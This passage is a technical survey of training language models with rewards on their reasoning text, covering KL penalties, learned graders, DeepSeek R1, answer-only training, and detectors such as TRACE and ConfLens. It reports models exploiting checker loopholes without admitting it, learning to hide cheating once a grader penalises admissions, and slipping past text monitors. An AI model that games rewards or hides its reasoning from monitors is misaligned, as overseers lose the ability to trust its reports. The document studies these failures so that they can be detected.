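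The models learned to use the loopholes with or without a KL penalty. In all three repetitions with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the model more often exploited a loophole without mentioning it in its rationale when the penalty was applied. With Qwen2.5-32B, the share of such unfaithful rationales rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it, based on one run of each.

The researchers' favoured explanation is that the reference model reasons about solving the problem honestly, so the penalty pulls the rationale back towards that kind of text. The loopholes were simple enough to use without any written reasoning, so the test reward did not counteract this. The penalty was only about 2–3% of the total loss. When the researchers applied it only to the program, the rate of unfaithful rationales roughly halved.

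These rationales are unfaithful rather than degenerate, and the setting is narrow, with the same three loopholes in every problem. UK AISI does not know whether leading developers use such a penalty. Still, a penalty added to keep rationales readable may also keep them from showing that the model is exploiting a loophole.

### Stopping early and using several graders

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested several other limits on reasoning text. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator assigned to "yes" when given the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" In the main experiment, the evaluator was the policy itself, with its current parameters.

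Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run with true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The rationales had filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping when validation accuracy peaks avoids the collapse but leaves the evaluator as easy to fool as before. Stopping this way also requires some correct answers to measure accuracy against. If the trainer wants readable reasoning, accuracy may be the wrong signal for when to stop, since rationales can lose their content without accuracy falling.

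They then used four evaluators: the policy and three frozen models from different developers. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities, which acts like a product of the probabilities. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but this reward corresponds to a probability of 0.31. One low probability should therefore have kept the reward low. The reward curve became smoother, but the same collapse followed because the policy found wording that most of the evaluators accepted.

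Earlier research on ordinary answers had come to a similar conclusion. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning with ensembles that also differed in their pretraining. Coste and colleagues had argued the same year, using synthetic preference labels, that ensembles were an effective remedy for reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* used human labels and found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but fail to prevent several real hacks. Its explanation is that disagreement between models with the same pretraining reveals uncertainty caused by limited preference data, but not flaws they all learned in pretraining.

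Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) and *UMM-RM* (2025) describe methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one, or give a shared model several small add-ons. These studies also concern ordinary answers, so the experiment by Rentschler and Roberts is more relevant to rationales, although all four of its evaluators were small and none had special training as a judge.

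### Keeping the grader up to date

Retraining a grader on the policy's new outputs can help it keep up with changes in the policy's wording, but those outputs need new labels. In Rentschler and Roberts's main experiment, the policy was its own evaluator, so the evaluator changed with every update, but the collapse still happened. In shorter runs, they saw little difference between this evaluator and a frozen copy. Neither version learned that the stock phrases accompanied wrong answers.

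Retraining with labels has better evidence behind it. The model that predicted critique rewards in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* stayed accurate only when the researchers kept retraining it. That test involved reasoning text, since the critiques were a judge's reasons for its verdicts. Fan and colleagues suggest using the improved policy to generate new preference pairs for the next reward model, but leave this for future work. If a model also decides which rationale in each pair is better, its blind spots could carry over into the labels.

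As Cheng and colleagues did with a process reward model, Rentschler and Roberts had more success with a few true answers. They included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a random share of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable in long runs with a share of 10% and declined only slightly with 1%.

Checking 1% of questions is surprisingly close to enough, and the logarithm in the reward may be part of the reason. A stock phrase that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the policy's reward by about 0.1. If an evaluator with access to the true answer gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.0001, the policy loses about 9. When one question in a hundred is checked, that loss averages about 0.09 per question, which nearly cancels the gain. With a reward between 0 and 1, the policy could lose at most 1 on a checked question, so the trainer would probably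 have to check answers more often.

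## Whether to reward the reasoning text at all

A trainer can limit the damage from a rationale score with gates, weights and retrained graders, or drop the score and reward only the answer. Supporters of answer-only rewards argue that models will exploit any learned score for reasoning over long training runs, that such scores seldom help enough to justify the effort, and that reasoning is better evidence of what a model is doing when no grader has shaped it. The evidence for these claims varies widely in strength, and answer-only training itself produces guesswork, leftover text and unreadable passages.

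### What DeepSeek left alone and what it scored

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case of answer-only training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The work later appeared in Nature as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The researchers trained a base model with 671 billion parameters using GRPO, sampling 16 responses per question. The reward checked accuracy and format but put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

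Guo and colleagues avoided using neural reward models to score either outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks, because they had observed that the policy exploits such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the models also takes a lot of computing and complicates the pipeline. Finally, the researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the policy could discover.

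Their published example of exploitation comes from a reward model for helpfulness, which graded the summary that the user reads, not the reasoning. Its reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. The example shows that a very large policy can exploit a learned reward, but it doesn't show how well a process reward would have worked.

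Smaller experiments fill part of that gap. PURE's step scores raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the policy was exploiting them by step 270 when they were the only reward. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so a process reward would have had to resist exploitation for far longer.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the model meant for users, DeepSeek did shape the reasoning. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of rationales in a conversational style, then rewarded the share of words in the target language. A safety reward model also scored the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek later selected about 600,000 reasoning examples for another round of fine-tuning, removing rationales with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. So DeepSeek objected to learned scores for the quality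 of reasoning, but was willing to use a reward based on counting words in the target language.

Guo and colleagues tested the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas language mixing grew steadily worse without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. Readable text is worth that small loss, and the reward is hard to over-optimize because it cannot exceed 1.

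The worry about human patterns of reasoning is harder to assess. The table shows percent accuracy for the two models.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 65.9 |

R1 scored almost ten points lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and sixteen points higher on LiveCodeBench. R1 was also trained on about 800,000 supervised examples that R1-Zero lacked, so it is unclear how much of either difference came from making its reasoning more human. Still, R1 was not clearly worse than R1-Zero.

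Answer-only training also depends on answers that a program can check. Guo and colleagues found no reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so for those tasks they used supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### Process rewards that did not help

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, by Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), reports the most clearly negative result on process rewards. (This is not the Liu group that described GRPO and DAPO.) In one set of puzzles, a model has to work out a restaurant price. A typical clue compares two dishes, such as by giving the difference in price between three pizzas at one restaurant and six bowls of ramen at another. The model has to follow a chain of 5 to 14 such clues among many irrelevant ones. In half the puzzles one link is missing, and the correct answer is "Unknown". A second set tests chains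 of logical implications in a similar way.

Ordinary GRPO training brought three Qwen models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to exactly 50% accuracy on the price puzzles. The models got every unanswerable puzzle right and every answerable one wrong, which is the result of always writing "Unknown". Before training, the largest model had solved 0.7% of the answerable puzzles and 18.9% of the unanswerable ones, so "Unknown" was almost the only correct answer that training could reinforce.

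No process reward that Liu and colleagues tried gave a useful training signal, for any of the models or on either kind of puzzle. The price puzzles seem well suited to one, since a model that finds four prices out of ten deserves some credit. They split the rationales into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit tags. They rewarded the reasoning separately from the answer, and also tried a weighted mix of the two rewards. To score the reasoning, they used a language-model judge, rules that checked the intermediate prices, and measures based on entropy. They add that a plausible reward for the price puzzles looked quite different from one for the logic puzzles, which defeated their aim of a general method.

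The result deserves some weight because they tried so many designs, but they report it in a short appendix with no scores or training curves, so readers cannot tell which designs collapsed and which had no effect. The rules compared prices that have definite values, so an inaccurate grader can't be the whole explanation. The models may have been too weak at the task, a problem that also limited Yu and colleagues' rewards.

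Showing the models correct reasoning did help. The ANCHOR method adds one complete, correct solution to each group of five sampled responses. If all five are wrong, the added solution gets an advantage of about +2.24 and the others get −0.45 each, ignoring a small reward for length. The models reached 61%, 66% and 99% on the price puzzles. Practising on easier puzzles first brought two of the three above 94% but left the smallest at 50%.

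ANCHOR reinforces one particular rationale word by word, which is closer supervision than any process reward gives, so it hardly supports leaving the reasoning alone. This was practical here because the program that generated the puzzles could also write out the solutions.

### Reasoning as evidence about the model

The safety argument for not rewarding the reasoning text, which is separate from accuracy, is that developers use monitors that read this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat, and that OpenAI measures this property during training and again before deployment.

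Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning text is weaker evidence once training has made it look good. A rationale that a grader has shaped reflects the grader's preferences as well as whatever the model is doing, and a reader cannot separate the two.

The arithmetic of GRPO shows how penalising admissions of cheating could teach a model to hide it. Suppose that of eight responses to a programming problem, two cheat and admit it in the rationale, two cheat silently, and four make an honest attempt and fail. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, all four cheats get an advantage of +1. Training then makes cheating more common but does not favour hiding it. If a grader also reads the rationale and gives 0 to any response that admits to cheating, the two silent cheats get +1.73, and the other six responses, both open cheats and honest failures, get −0.58. In experiments,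 training against a monitor has sometimes removed signs of cheating from the reasoning text while the cheating continued.

In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI presents this as a best practice that it expects to revise, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI also recommends graders that penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. A grader that cannot read the reasoning would have to detect those attempts from the model's actions and output.

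DeepSeek's safety reward model scored R1's reasoning, which OpenAI now advises against. The two companies may have wanted different things from the text. R1's users can read its reasoning, so harmful content there is a problem in itself, whereas monitoring requires that content to stay visible.

Hiding the reasoning from graders does not guarantee that it will be honest. In UK AISI's experiments, no reward depended on what the rationale disclosed, yet about 70% of one model's rationales were unfaithful even without a KL penalty. The case for leaving reasoning unrewarded also depends on how the reasoning will be used. For a frontier model with access to tools, keeping the reasoning informative to a monitor may be worth losing several points of accuracy. But nobody monitors the reasoning of a small model that explains charts to people, and its purpose is to produce readable explanations.

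### Right answers by guesswork

The main argument for scoring the reasoning is that an outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a derivation. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often current models reach correct answers to scientific problems by a shortcut. They count a solution as a shortcut if its answer is correct but, at the step the problem is meant to test, the model searches, guesses or checks a remembered answer instead of deriving it. Testing candidates is acceptable if it covers every possibility, but recalling a chemical compound and checking that it fits one of the observations counts as a shortcut, because other compounds might fit too.

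An automatic judge flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers came from shortcuts. Excluding these answers can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly and Kimi-K3 answered 46.9%, but when only answers without a shortcut count, Kimi-K3 leads by 41.7% to 38.0%.

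These figures depend on a fairly weak judge. Ren and colleagues had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions, and the judge agreed with them 75.4% of the time. It found only 61% of the shortcuts the specialists found, so Ren and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds. But their figures also imply that the specialists considered about a third of the solutions flagged by the judge sound. Only one specialist labelled each solution, so we don't know how often two would have agreed.

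The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and finds six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaces the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the check proves that the answer is right. The search is good enough for getting the answer, though not for testing knowledge of number theory.

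Ren and colleagues also tried a prompt that discouraged shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model declined 27.3% of the time. Accuracy without shortcuts fell from 41.2% to 35.2%, which they describe as a more modest drop. But that six-point drop is nearly half of the overall 13.3-point drop, so the prompt also suppressed a good deal of sound reasoning.

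Ren and colleagues tested finished models and only conjecture a link to answer-only training. But such training can favor guessing. Suppose a full derivation of a hard problem succeeds 10% of the time and a guess checked against the problem's conditions succeeds 30% of the time. Guessing then receives three times as much outcome reward on average.

Scoring the reasoning would not necessarily make deriving earn more than guessing. A process reward model that checks steps for errors may find none, because the check of each candidate answer can be correct. A judge like the one Ren and colleagues built would do better. If a trainer withheld the reward from every solution it flagged, about 39% of shortcuts and 83% of sound derivations would still earn it. In the example, guessing would still earn more, 0.12 on average against 0.08 for deriving, though the gap would be much smaller. It could widen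 again once the policy learned which guesses the judge overlooks.

Rewarding the quality of reasoning text has worked better when the aim was a more informative explanation. Ramnath and colleagues' rewards improved accuracy and produced explanations that annotators preferred, and Yu and colleagues' rewards made rationales more informative without reducing accuracy. Both studies used small models and fairly short runs, so they don't contradict DeepSeek's experience with large models.

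### Reasoning that no longer does any work

Answer-only training can leave useless text in the rationale, because such text neither raises nor lowers the reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appeared alongside a high reward, whether or not it caused the reward, so a passage can stay long after the model has stopped needing it. Such leftovers are sometimes called vestigial reasoning.

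Suppose a policy decides whether customers should get a refund. Early in training, it is right 80% of the time when it first writes out the purchase date and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Training therefore makes it write the date more often. After many updates, the policy can be right 95% of the time with or without writing the date. Writing the date now makes no difference to the reward, so on average training doesn't remove it.

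Even if including the date became slightly harmful, the habit would fade slowly. If 99% of responses include the date, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a response without it. GRPO also needs both right and wrong answers in a group to learn from it, and at 95% accuracy only about a third of groups have both. If including the date and answering correctly are independent, only roughly one group in forty allows a useful comparison between responses with and without the date.

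Rationales can become empty even when only the answer is rewarded, if the rewarded behaviour conflicts with common sense. Suppose the company's records reward refusing refunds to its most loyal customers. A policy that mentions loyalty in its rationale will usually argue for the refund and get the answer wrong, but if it writes about something irrelevant, it can still apply the pattern it learned from the data. Training then favours rationales that leave out the deciding fact.

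This account fits Yu and colleagues' finding that answer-only rewards weakened the rationale's influence on the answer in nearly half of their tasks. The content moderation study mentioned earlier found a different outcome: answer-only training cut the reasoning to almost nothing.

Reasoning text that no longer affects the answer can still be useful to a reader. If a model always states the correct refund rule and then applies it without relying on that statement, the text still describes the model's behavior accurately. It becomes misleading if the behavior changes but the stated rule stays the same. A length penalty would remove much of this text, but it might also remove statements that a monitor could use.

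### Unreadable and copied text

Answer-only training does not reward readable reasoning. Guo and colleagues describe output from the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning as sometimes chaotic and difficult to read, even though that stage included the language reward. They suggest that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. The KL penalty probably did little to keep the text readable. They set its weight at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so gradual changes in style became part of the new reference.

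Jose (2025) found similar problems in many of the other reasoning models it examined, which wrote illegible passages in their reasoning and then returned to clear prose for the answer. When the models had to answer from the legible parts alone, their accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that some of the illegible text was useful to them. However, when the same model attempted a question repeatedly, its more legible attempts were no more or less accurate than the rest. Some of the illegible text may be left over from training, and a reader cannot tell which parts were useful.

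This makes illegible reasoning hard to score. A reward for readability might remove text that the model needs, as a penalty for length can. DeepSeek's language reward is mildly encouraging because it reduced accuracy only a little in coding and almost not at all in mathematics, but words in the wrong language are a much simpler fault than passages that nobody can follow.

When inputs are long, the reasoning can also copy from them, as Fang, Shen, Tang and Wang report in their 2026 preprint on GEAR. An outcome reward doesn't penalize this as long as the answer is right. Some copying is sensible, because quoting the relevant clause of a contract is a good way to start reasoning about it, but copying whole pages is closer to padding. Most of the repetition measures that trainers use would miss it, because they compare a rationale only with itself and not with the prompt. To discourage it, a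 trainer would have to count the runs of words that the rationale shares with the input, and set the limit high enough to allow quotation.

### Grading the explanation instead

A trainer can grade some parts of the model's output and leave others ungraded. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model read only the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning. This is compatible with OpenAI's advice, and it lets the trainer ask for clear explanations without grading the text that a monitor reads.

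Grading only the summary can still affect the reasoning, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including tokens hidden from the grader. If the grader gives confident summaries higher scores, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before them. The trainer could apply the summary's score only to the summary's tokens and train the reasoning on the answer check alone. But the same parameters produce both texts, so habits learned in one may still spread to the other.

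The summary also becomes a rationale, with a grader that the policy can exploit. Ferreira and colleagues' reward models scored explanations that hid a forbidden source higher than ones that admitted it, and a summary grader without access to the reasoning is just as easy to mislead. Someone could compare the summary with the reasoning outside training and look for influences that only the reasoning mentions. That comparison works only while the reasoning is still related to the answer.

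## Detecting empty or repetitive reasoning during and after training

Rationales can become repetitive or empty whether or not a trainer rewards them, so every training run needs a way to detect this. At each step, a trainer can log measurements that take little compute and stop the run when they look wrong. After training, slower tests can check whether the model still uses its reasoning to reach the answer.

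### What to log during a run

The proxy reward alone is a poor way to detect reward hacking, because it rises in both good and bad runs. The trainer also needs to measure accuracy on questions whose known answers are not used in the reward. Cheng and colleagues logged such answer checks when they trained only on a process reward model, and this let them spot the hacking at step 270. A few hundred questions are enough for a rough check. With 400 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 points, so a seven-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

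The other measurements help to explain a fall in accuracy, and some can give warning before it.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rises, held-out accuracy falls | The policy is exploiting the scorer | Go back to a checkpoint from before the split and read the highest-scoring responses |
| Length and cut-off responses rise, accuracy does not | Padding or loops | Look for a reward that grows with length, and read the ends of the longest responses |
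| Length falls to a few tokens, reward stays high | The grader accepts empty text, or the questions need no reasoning | Regrade the short responses with a stricter checker |
| Step count soars or drops to one | The policy is splitting or merging steps | Rescore the responses with a rule that ignores the number of steps |
| Correct answers become repetitive | Training is now reinforcing loops | Stop at once |
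| Entropy falls quickly | Stock phrases or loops, but possibly ordinary learning | Compare responses to different questions |
| KL divergence jumps | The policy has moved far from the reference model, for better or worse | Read a random sample |

Length and KL divergence are weaker evidence than they seem. When Wang and colleagues hid answers in mathematics prompts, both changed in similar ways whether or not the model learned to copy them. Entropy is also ambiguous. It fell when the agents in *VAGEN* began to reuse stock sentences, but it should also fall when a policy gets better at its task.

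Several measurements moving together are more convincing, as in the runs that collapsed when Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Conditional Reward Modeling, used an ordinary process reward model. They measured repetition by

repeat score = max(1 − U₂/T₂, 1 − U₃/T₃)

where Uₙ/Tₙ is the share of n-grams that are different, as in the diversity measure. A 100-word passage written ten times scores about 0.9. Before counting, they delete formulas and code. This keeps a derivation from looking repetitive because it reuses an expression, but it also hides a loop made only of formulas. Sound prose repeats more word pairs as it gets longer, so a trainer should compare the score with that of earlier responses of similar length.

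In one of their examples of such a response, the model is told that the fourth and sixth terms of an arithmetic sequence add up to 18 and is asked for the sum of the first nine terms. It correctly works out that the fifth term is 9, which makes the answer 9 × 9 = 81, but it writes 9 × 99. It then starts again, writes the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms" several times, and ends with lines that contain only "Let" or "Let9". Someone who read only the first half would see competent algebra with one error and miss the repetition.

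### PURE's collapse at step 365

A late collapse in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with PURE shows why a trainer should log repetition separately for correct and incorrect answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with true answers for a tenth of the problems and twice the usual process rewards. For 360 steps, incorrect responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but training remained stable, presumably because incorrect responses earned too little reward to reinforce these traits. During this period, no correct responses hit the length limit or were highly repetitive.

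Both shares rose above zero at step 361. By step 365, rewards and accuracy were dropping sharply. Each step was a single gradient update, so the policy collapsed within five updates of the first warning.

A combined looping rate for correct and incorrect responses could easily have hidden the warning. Suppose 40% of responses are incorrect and a tenth of those loop, so that 4% of all responses loop. If 1% of the correct responses start to loop as well, the combined rate rises only to 4.6%, which looks like noise, while the rate for correct responses rises from 0% to 1%. Comparing the reward with accuracy would not have helped here, because both fell together.

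Five updates leave little time for a person to react. A trainer who measured accuracy every 50 steps might have discovered the collapse long after it happened. An automatic rule could pause the run when more than two correct responses in one step are highly repetitive, or about 0.4% of the 512 responses that Cheng and colleagues generated per step. That figure is based on one run, and other policies may produce a few harmless loops, so trainers need to set the threshold from the early steps of each run.

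Pausing training helps only if there is a sound checkpoint to return to. Cheng and colleagues saved one every 50 steps, so the last one before the trouble would be from step 350. Resuming with the same reward would risk the same collapse. The obvious change is to lower the weight of the process rewards, since training at the ordinary weight had been as stable as training on verifiable rewards alone.

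### What the repetition score missed

Cheng and colleagues measured repetition by comparing the suffixes of a response rather than counting n-grams. A suffix is the text from any given position to the end. If two suffixes begin with the same long stretch of text, that stretch occurs twice in the response. For example, ABCABC has the suffixes ABCABC and ABC, which share their first three letters. The suffixes BCABC and BC share their first two, and CABC and C share their first one.

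A common version of this score sorts the suffixes alphabetically, adds up the lengths of the prefixes that neighbouring suffixes share, and divides by n(n + 1)/2, the number of substrings in a text of n characters. ABCABC scores 6/21, or 0.29. A long passage written k times scores about (1 − 1/k)², which is 0.25 for two copies and 0.81 for ten.

Cheng and colleagues call a response highly repetitive if it scores above 0.2. In the version above, a response scores at most about f² if a loop fills a fraction f of it. A response whose last 40% is pure repetition therefore scores at most about 0.16, which is below the threshold. The same response would have an n-gram score of at least about 0.4, so logging both scores would help a trainer catch loops early.

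Cheng and colleagues tried giving repetitive correct responses a reward of 0 instead of 1, but this did not help much. They attribute this to the policy learning to repeat itself in near-synonyms. "The pens cost 36 dollars" and "Thirty-six dollars is the price of the pens" have the same meaning but share only short runs of characters, so the repetition score stays low.

The mix of rewards may be another reason. If the run used the usual mix, only about a tenth of the problems had an answer reward to remove. On the rest, the policy trained on process rewards alone, and zeroing the answer reward would not have changed the process rewards. Cheng and colleagues note that their process reward model's training data contained no such repetition.

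A rule that ignores wording might have worked better. Some correct responses reached the length limit, so the checker must have found the answer before the response ended. A trainer could withhold the reward from any response that hits the limit or continues after its final answer, much as Rahman and colleagues did to stop their policy from adding unrelated problems. A policy could not get around that rule by using synonyms, but it could still repeat itself before giving the answer.

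### Cutting the reasoning short

Even if a rationale contains no repetition, the model may not need it to answer correctly. To test this, a researcher can cut the rationale at several points, force the model to answer immediately, and see how early the answers become correct. The table gives invented results for four rationales. Each value is the share of five forced answers that earn the reward.

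| Share of rationale kept | Derivation | Copied answer | Short derivation, then padding | Filler that aids computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

The area summarises each column in one number. For the derivation it is 0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1/2), or about 0.28. A high area means the model could have earned its reward with little of the text. The top row helps explain a high area: the model that copied its answer needs no rationale, while the model with the padded rationale needs only the first quarter of it. The last column shows a weakness of the test, since meaningless text can score nearly as low as a derivation.

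Wang and colleagues turned this into a detector called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). At each cut, they close the reasoning, open the answer and estimate the expected proxy reward. For mathematics they sample five answers, and for code they use the share of tests that one program passes. They flag a response if the area under the resulting reward curve exceeds the average for the policy before training, because a policy solving harder problems should need more of its rationale.

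They tested TRACE on models they had trained to exploit planted loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt contained the answer or the checker accepted any negative number. In code, either the prompt contained a solution or the checker accepted any program with the word "else". To label each response, they removed the loophole or planted a wrong hint and checked whether the response still succeeded.

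Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors, which are language models that read each rationale for signs of cheating. They report that TRACE improved on their strongest monitor, which had 72 billion parameters, by over 65% in mathematics, and on a 32-billion-parameter monitor by over 30% in code. In finding the exploits of a single 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for the monitor. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor under 0.1.

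Reading the rationale was not enough to detect the negative-number loophole. The model wrote an ordinary solution and added a minus sign to the final answer, so the text contained almost nothing suspicious. When forced to answer early, however, the model already gave negative answers. The monitor reading the text did much better when Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a small calculation, because the model had to write the calculation down.

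TRACE can also help find a loophole that nobody knows about. Wang and colleagues planted answers in about a quarter of the training data, sorted the responses into two groups by their TRACE scores, and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the question number as the leak. The same procedure failed when they grouped the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead.

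### Committing to an answer too early

TRACE must generate several answers at every cut and score them with a checker. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind Conditional Reward Modeling) propose ConfLens, which takes less compute. It forces the model to begin its answer after each reasoning step and records only the probabilities of the next token. It measures confidence as the negative entropy of these probabilities, the same quantity used as a low-entropy reward, and then computes the area under the confidence curve. A large area means that the model settled on an answer early, whether or not the answer was right. This differs from the entropy in a training log, which averages over all the text that the policy writes.

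Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one setting, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In another, the answer appeared in the prompt without comment. In the third, the checker also accepted any multiple of 5 in mathematics and any answer containing a "2" in code. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B, with GPT-4o as the text monitor.

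| Task and loophole | Text monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, unmarked answer | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, unmarked answer | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

A detector that flagged every response would score 0.67 if half of them were shortcuts. On that assumption, none of the three methods is useful for code with the professor's hint. In the other settings, ConfLens does about as well as TRACE in mathematics and somewhat better in code, and Zhang and colleagues report that ConfLens is about 15 times as fast. TRACE still scores higher in some settings, such as Llama-3.2-3B with the unmarked answer in mathematics, where it scored 0.937 and ConfLens scored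 0.890.

Looking at a single token can be misleading. If every answer to a coding question is a list, the model can be certain of the opening bracket without knowing anything about the contents. Shortcuts in code were harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers, but the predictable opening bracket may also be part of the reason.

Asking the models how confident they were did not work for detecting shortcuts. When asked whether an answer would pass the checker, the models usually gave lower confidence for shortcuts than for honest reasoning. A trainer who relied on these reports would usually look for early confidence in the honest responses instead of the shortcuts.

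Zhang and colleagues also used ConfLens to warn reward models. When ConfLens flagged a response, they appended a sentence saying the response probably did not match how the model had reached its decision. This made the reward models less likely to accept shortcuts, and a plain warning worked better than one with a percentage. Ferreira and colleagues' appended admissions work on the same principle but require the trainer to know which part of the prompt to remove.

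### What early certainty does not prove

A model may know the answer early because the question is easy. Wang and colleagues found that their models relied less on the rationale when trained on multiple-choice questions and word puzzles, where a model can guess from a few candidates. Comparing each question's area before and after training helps identify easy questions, since their area should have been high before training too.

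The model may also have finished a real derivation and gone on to check it. If training encourages longer checking, the area rises on all questions, including those without a loophole. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring that rise on questions known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, though they have not tested this. Some of the extra text may be worth keeping, because this test cannot distinguish padding from a check that confirms the answer.

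The threshold also fails if the starting policy already exploits hints, because that policy's average area is then too high. If a model writes no rationale, like the 1.5-billion-parameter one in the coding experiments, there is no text to cut, but a simple length count is enough to detect this.

Wang and colleagues advise caution about penalising a high TRACE score during training, because they expect the policy to learn to reveal the exploited answer only at the end of its rationale. Yu and colleagues trained on causal importance, a related measure, and their rationales improved, but their runs were fairly short. A detector is safer when it is kept out of the reward, since training then doesn't reward the policy for evading it.

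### Removing, replacing and rewording the text

Truncation shows when the answer becomes available, but not which property of the text made it available. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) test this by removing the whole rationale, replacing it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated task, or having another model reword it. They then measure the probability of the model's original answer. The table shows what they expect from each kind of rationale.

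| Role of the rationale | Reasoning removed | Unrelated reasoning | Reworded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses its meaning | Probability falls | Probability falls | Little change |
| The model had already chosen the answer | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
| The model needs some text, whatever its content | Probability falls | Little change | Little change |
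| The wording carries a hidden code | Probability falls | Probability falls | Probability falls |

A repetitive or vacuous rationale should usually match the second or third row. To turn the change from removing the reasoning into a score, Liu and colleagues use

necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀)

where p is the probability of the answer after the original rationale and p₀ the probability without it. If p is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1, necessity is 0.91. But if the model is nearly certain both times, with 0.999 and 0.99, necessity is still 0.82, although removing the rationale hardly mattered. Anyone who uses this score should look at the two probabilities as well.

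To validate the tests, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to show each fault, using 5,000 examples for each of three puzzle tasks. Each test identified the fault it was designed to detect. The signal from rewording was strongest early in training and then weakened on one task, so they recommend testing several checkpoints instead of only the last.

These were favourable conditions. To produce a model that had already chosen its answer, they put the answer in the prompt and left it there when they removed the reasoning, so the model was almost certain to answer correctly. They also trained the faults in by imitation, and faults that develop during reinforcement learning may be less clear-cut. Finally, a model that has always seen reasoning in a certain format may do badly without it simply because the situation is unfamiliar.

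### When filler helps the model

Text that is uninformative to a reader can still help a model answer. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers, whatever their content. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Pfau and colleagues trained models to keep their performance with meaningless dots in place of reasoning.

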